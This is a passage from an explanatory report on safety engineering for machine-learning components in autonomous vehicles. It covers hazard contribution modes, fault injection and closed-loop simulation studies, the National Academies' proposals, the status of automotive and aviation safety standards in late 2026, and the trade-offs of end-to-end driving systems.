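A descriptor could also store the distribution of the training data, so that a tool could compare it with live data. In 2021 the descriptors were still a plan. Their main limitation is that people can record only the facts they know. For example, the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested depended on a camera height that perhaps nobody had thought of as a requirement. The study also can't measure the overall benefit of better communication, because the researchers counted only problems that it would have solved.

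### Tracing a hazard back to an output

A contract with hundreds of terms is hard to maintain, so engineers need to know which terms matter for safety. In *hazard analysis*, they start from possible harms and work out what could cause them. The usual method for a component is *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which they list the ways it can fail and trace the effects of each failure through the system.

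Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, argue that this misses something, because a learned module can cause harm without failing. They sort hazardous outputs by whether the output is accurate and whether developers expected that kind of performance:

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane detector precisely locates old lane markings that roadworks have replaced | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is, and the car drifts across it |
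| Unexpected | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by banking left, the best move in its training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The paper distinguishes the largest error the requirements allow from the largest error the system can survive. Suppose the requirements let the detector misplace a pedestrian by 1 metre, but the planner leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance when passing pedestrians. A detector that is off by 0.9 metres meets the requirement and would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but its error may still cause a collision.

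The mode also suggests a remedy. Developers can prepare for a hazard they expect by adding examples of it to the training and test data. For hazards they haven't thought of, Smith and colleagues rely more on run-time monitors and fallback modes. Whether a hazard is expected depends as much on what the developers think of as on the component. In Tempe, Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software had no rule for assigning such pedestrians the goal of crossing the street.

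The analysis is incomplete for interface failures because Smith and colleagues leave interactions with other components out of scope. These interactions can determine whether an error is harmful. The same 0.9-metre error, for example, would be harmless with a planner that left 2 metres of clearance. A team can fill the gap by asking, for each item in the contract, what the receiving code would do if that item were missing, late, in the wrong unit or wrong for a whole second.

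### Four ways to test the parts together

Ordinary coverage figures reveal little about such questions, as the untested confidence checks in Rasa showed. Four other methods test the connection more directly.

| Method | What it finds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Changes in output on situations that cars have already met | How the world would have reacted |
| Running a new model silently beside the old one | Faults in the live data, and disagreements between the models | The consequences of the new model's choices |
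| Fault injection at the interface | How the receiving code copes with bad outputs | How often those outputs occur |
| Closed-loop simulation | Errors that build up as the car acts on its own outputs | Anything the simulator doesn't model |

Replaying recorded data takes few resources and is repeatable. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that 87 of 100 surveyed developers used simulation, and 55% agreed that one reason was its ability to replay recorded data for testing a new release. Replay works well for a detector, because its output doesn't change the recorded pictures, but it works badly once the new software would have driven differently. If the recorded car kept a steady speed and the new planner brakes at 7 m/s², the car should be 3.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 14 metres behind after two, so the planner is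 reacting to pictures taken from the wrong place.

Silent running uses live data, so it can reveal training-serving skew that a replay of saved features would miss. The shadow comparison in the Harbormaster drill caught a planted bug this way. When the two models disagree, it is hard to decide which was right, and a person may have to look at each case. At ten pictures a second, two detectors that disagree on 0.1% of pictures produce 36 disagreements an hour in every car. As with replay, the old model is still driving, so a test can run for months without showing what the new model's mistakes would cause.

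*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose. For *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues altered the information that a simulated car's perception software passed to its control software. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The team compared 9,661 runs with faults to 8,695 without. About 1% of the runs without faults ended in a collision, and the closest vehicle in those runs came within 8.62 metres on average.

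| Fault | Odds of a collision, compared with no fault | Change in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | −1.85 m |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 times | −1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.8 times | −1.11 m |
| Shifted positions | 1.5 times (could be chance) | −1.52 m |

The averages hide large differences between faults. Rotating positions 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, but rotating them 25° to the left had no clear effect. Faults involving the third crossing vehicle lowered the odds to about a quarter of the normal level. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such results to the layout and traffic at this junction, the only one they tested.

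The distance figures are harder to interpret. Rotating positions 5° to the left brought the car 1.67 metres closer to other vehicles, and rotating them 25° to the left brought it 1.69 metres closer. A harmless fault and a large one shouldn't have the same effect, so part of the reduction may come from some other difference between the runs with and without faults. The collision results are more convincing because they vary with the fault.

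The delay results show how fault injection can supply numbers for a contract. A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no clear effect, while 40 cycles tripled the odds of a collision. For this car at this junction, the delay limit should fall between these two values, and further runs could narrow the range.

An injected fault should also last as long as a real one. A test that drops 1% of detections at random would almost never make the tracker lose a pedestrian, for the reason given earlier. Nascimento and colleagues made the probability and persistence of each fault adjustable, and they cite other work that uses production data to model how errors follow one another over time.

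Engineers can also inject faults further upstream, in the sensors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a tool that adds camera and laser sensor faults to Apollo and searches for settings that make Apollo drive unsafely. The tool found such settings, and the team followed up with physical experiments. Sensor faults have a known physical cause, but the results apply to one set of sensors. Faults injected at the interface test the planner regardless of the sensors, but may include errors that no real detector makes.

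### Closed-loop simulation with some of the work done by proof

In a closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. Vin and colleagues used one to test an automatic braking system that must keep its distance from the car ahead. The system takes the median of three distance readings:

- The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough.
- The laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy in air without rain or snow.
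- A learned camera system has no guarantee.

When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate. The median then equals one of those two or lies between them, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Both conditions held in 35% of the cases, so the team could spend all its simulation time on the other 65%.

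After eight hours, the combined method showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Simulating the whole system without the proof gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time and at the same confidence. The combined method reached a better bound in 15 minutes than plain simulation did in eight hours. For a second system, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bounds were 99.81% with the combined method and 99.61% with plain simulation.

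These figures are lower bounds on safety, not measured failure rates, and 94.59% would be far too low for a real car. The evidence on the learned part is also weak, because the simulated "camera" reported the true distance plus a little random noise, which is much easier to handle than a neural network that can miss a car for a second at a time. The team also assumed that the makers' guarantees were true. Still, the experiment shows that known facts about the conventional parts can reduce the testing a learned part needs.

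Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the proofs for the similarly complex drone system in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the agent, but people still have to check that the contract matches what they intend.

### The National Academies' proposals

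*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* proposes a scenario-based development process. Engineers list the situations a system is meant to handle, such as turning right across a crosswalk in rain. For each situation and each learned component, they then specify how much training data to collect, how varied it must be, and the maximum error rate allowed.

A single average can hide poor performance in some conditions. A detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 10.5% at night has an overall miss rate of 1% if 5% of its pictures are taken at night. It meets a 1% limit on the average but is dangerous at night. Separate limits for day and night would expose the high miss rate at night.

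The National Academies want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the whole system to have a detector for when the system is outside its intended conditions. A separate team should collect its own data for the final tests. The planner should take uncertainty into account. For example, if the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down as it approaches, which gives the cameras a better view and leaves more room to stop.

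The study acknowledges that the proposals can't remove the basic problem. A detector of unfamiliar objects will also make errors. Engineers can test it on objects they kept out of the training data, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the system will encounter.

In the study, the National Academies distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating the system that contains it, and call the second "largely a green field". Mathematical verification of neural networks still works mainly on small images and on networks orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models in use. The study's ten research gaps include the need for better methods of evaluating integrated systems. Because the study is a research agenda and doesn't test the process it proposes, its value lies in its diagnosis of the problems.

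### Safety standards in late 2026

Companies that build cars or aircraft usually have to show that they followed recognised standards. Four are most relevant here:

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles | 2018 edition current, third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from vehicle functions that work as designed but not well enough | Published in 2022 |
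| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft |

ISO 26262 covers the conventional side of an interface in detail, including messages that arrive late, corrupted, repeated or not at all. Its methods for testing combined software include interface tests and fault injection. But according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard's part on hazard analysis excludes "nominal performance". For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in low sun while working exactly as its developers built it, with every message delivered correctly.

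ISO 21448 calls for companies to look for conditions that reveal a function's weaknesses and to evaluate sensing, planning and the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 connects the vehicle's safety requirements to those for an AI component and its data. Both documents prescribe a process and the evidence to collect, but the company decides how well calibrated a score must be and how many misses in a row a tracker can tolerate.

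The third edition of ISO 26262 is due in 2027, according to *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a post by the safety certification company UL. The Chinese version, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), adds that the edition will adapt the software part to machine learning, give guidance on training data and align with PAS 8800. The part on supporting processes reached the ballot stage on 14 October (ISO, 2026). Another part exempts systems whose development began before publication, according to its project page, ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*. If the other parts have the same exemption, many cars now in development will never have to meet the new edition.

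The aviation standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just announced that a draft was open for public comment. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Documents with supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027, so manufacturers may have to use the standard without them for six months.

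### Removing the inner interfaces

An *end-to-end* driving system uses a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. It has no separate detector, tracker or planner, so it lacks most of the interfaces in the simplified car.

In 2022, end-to-end driving models were a minority approach. Of the developers Lou and colleagues surveyed, 69% worked on systems with several modules and 31% on end-to-end models. All ten developers they interviewed, each from a different company, worked on modules. Interviewees said that end-to-end models struggled with complicated traffic and did badly in unfamiliar conditions. That objection has weakened since early 2024, when Tesla began sending customers software in which, according to the company, one network replaced more than 300,000 lines of ordinary code for driving on city streets.

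Supporters of a single network can point to many of the failures at interfaces between modules, where one module discards confidence scores and second-best labels that the next could have used. A single network can keep this information, and developers can train it on how well the car drives instead of on detection scores that may not matter to the planner.

Critics reply that engineers use these same interfaces to check the system. After the Tempe crash, investigators could reconstruct the label and predicted path at each moment, and Uber could correct the rule that discarded earlier positions. If a single network had driven the car, they would have had the sensor data and the commands, but little in between that a person could read. Engineers also cannot run the d² test on a distance that the software never outputs.

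Retesting is another burden. Lou and colleagues calculate that showing a system fails catastrophically less than once in 10 million hours takes at least 10 million hours of driving, or about 1,141 years for one car. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as long, even if no failures occur. In principle, engineers have to restart the count after retraining a single network. They can reuse evidence about the unchanged parts of a modular system, but they still have to test the whole, because a better detector can make a learned planner drive worse.

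An end-to-end system also keeps its outer interfaces. It needs correctly timestamped pictures from a camera at the right height, and other code has to carry out its plan. The planner that Zhu and colleagues retrained drove worse partly because the car executed only the first half second of each plan, which could also happen in an end-to-end system.

Current designs often combine the two approaches. UniAD, a research system from 2023, trains perception, prediction and planning together but still outputs tracked objects, a map and predicted paths. In December 2025 Waymo described a related design. It passes learned signals between its networks but also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path. Designers can also put an independent obstacle check, like the one Bansal and colleagues designed, after an end-to-end planner.

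A readable list of objects is useful evidence only if the planner relies on it. In a hybrid, the planner may also receive learned signals that nobody can read, so it can ignore a pedestrian who is on the list or brake for one who isn't. Engineers can partly test this reliance with fault injection, by deleting a pedestrian from the list and seeing whether the planned path changes. If the path doesn't change, a correct list shows that the perception networks found the pedestrian, but not that the car will stop.
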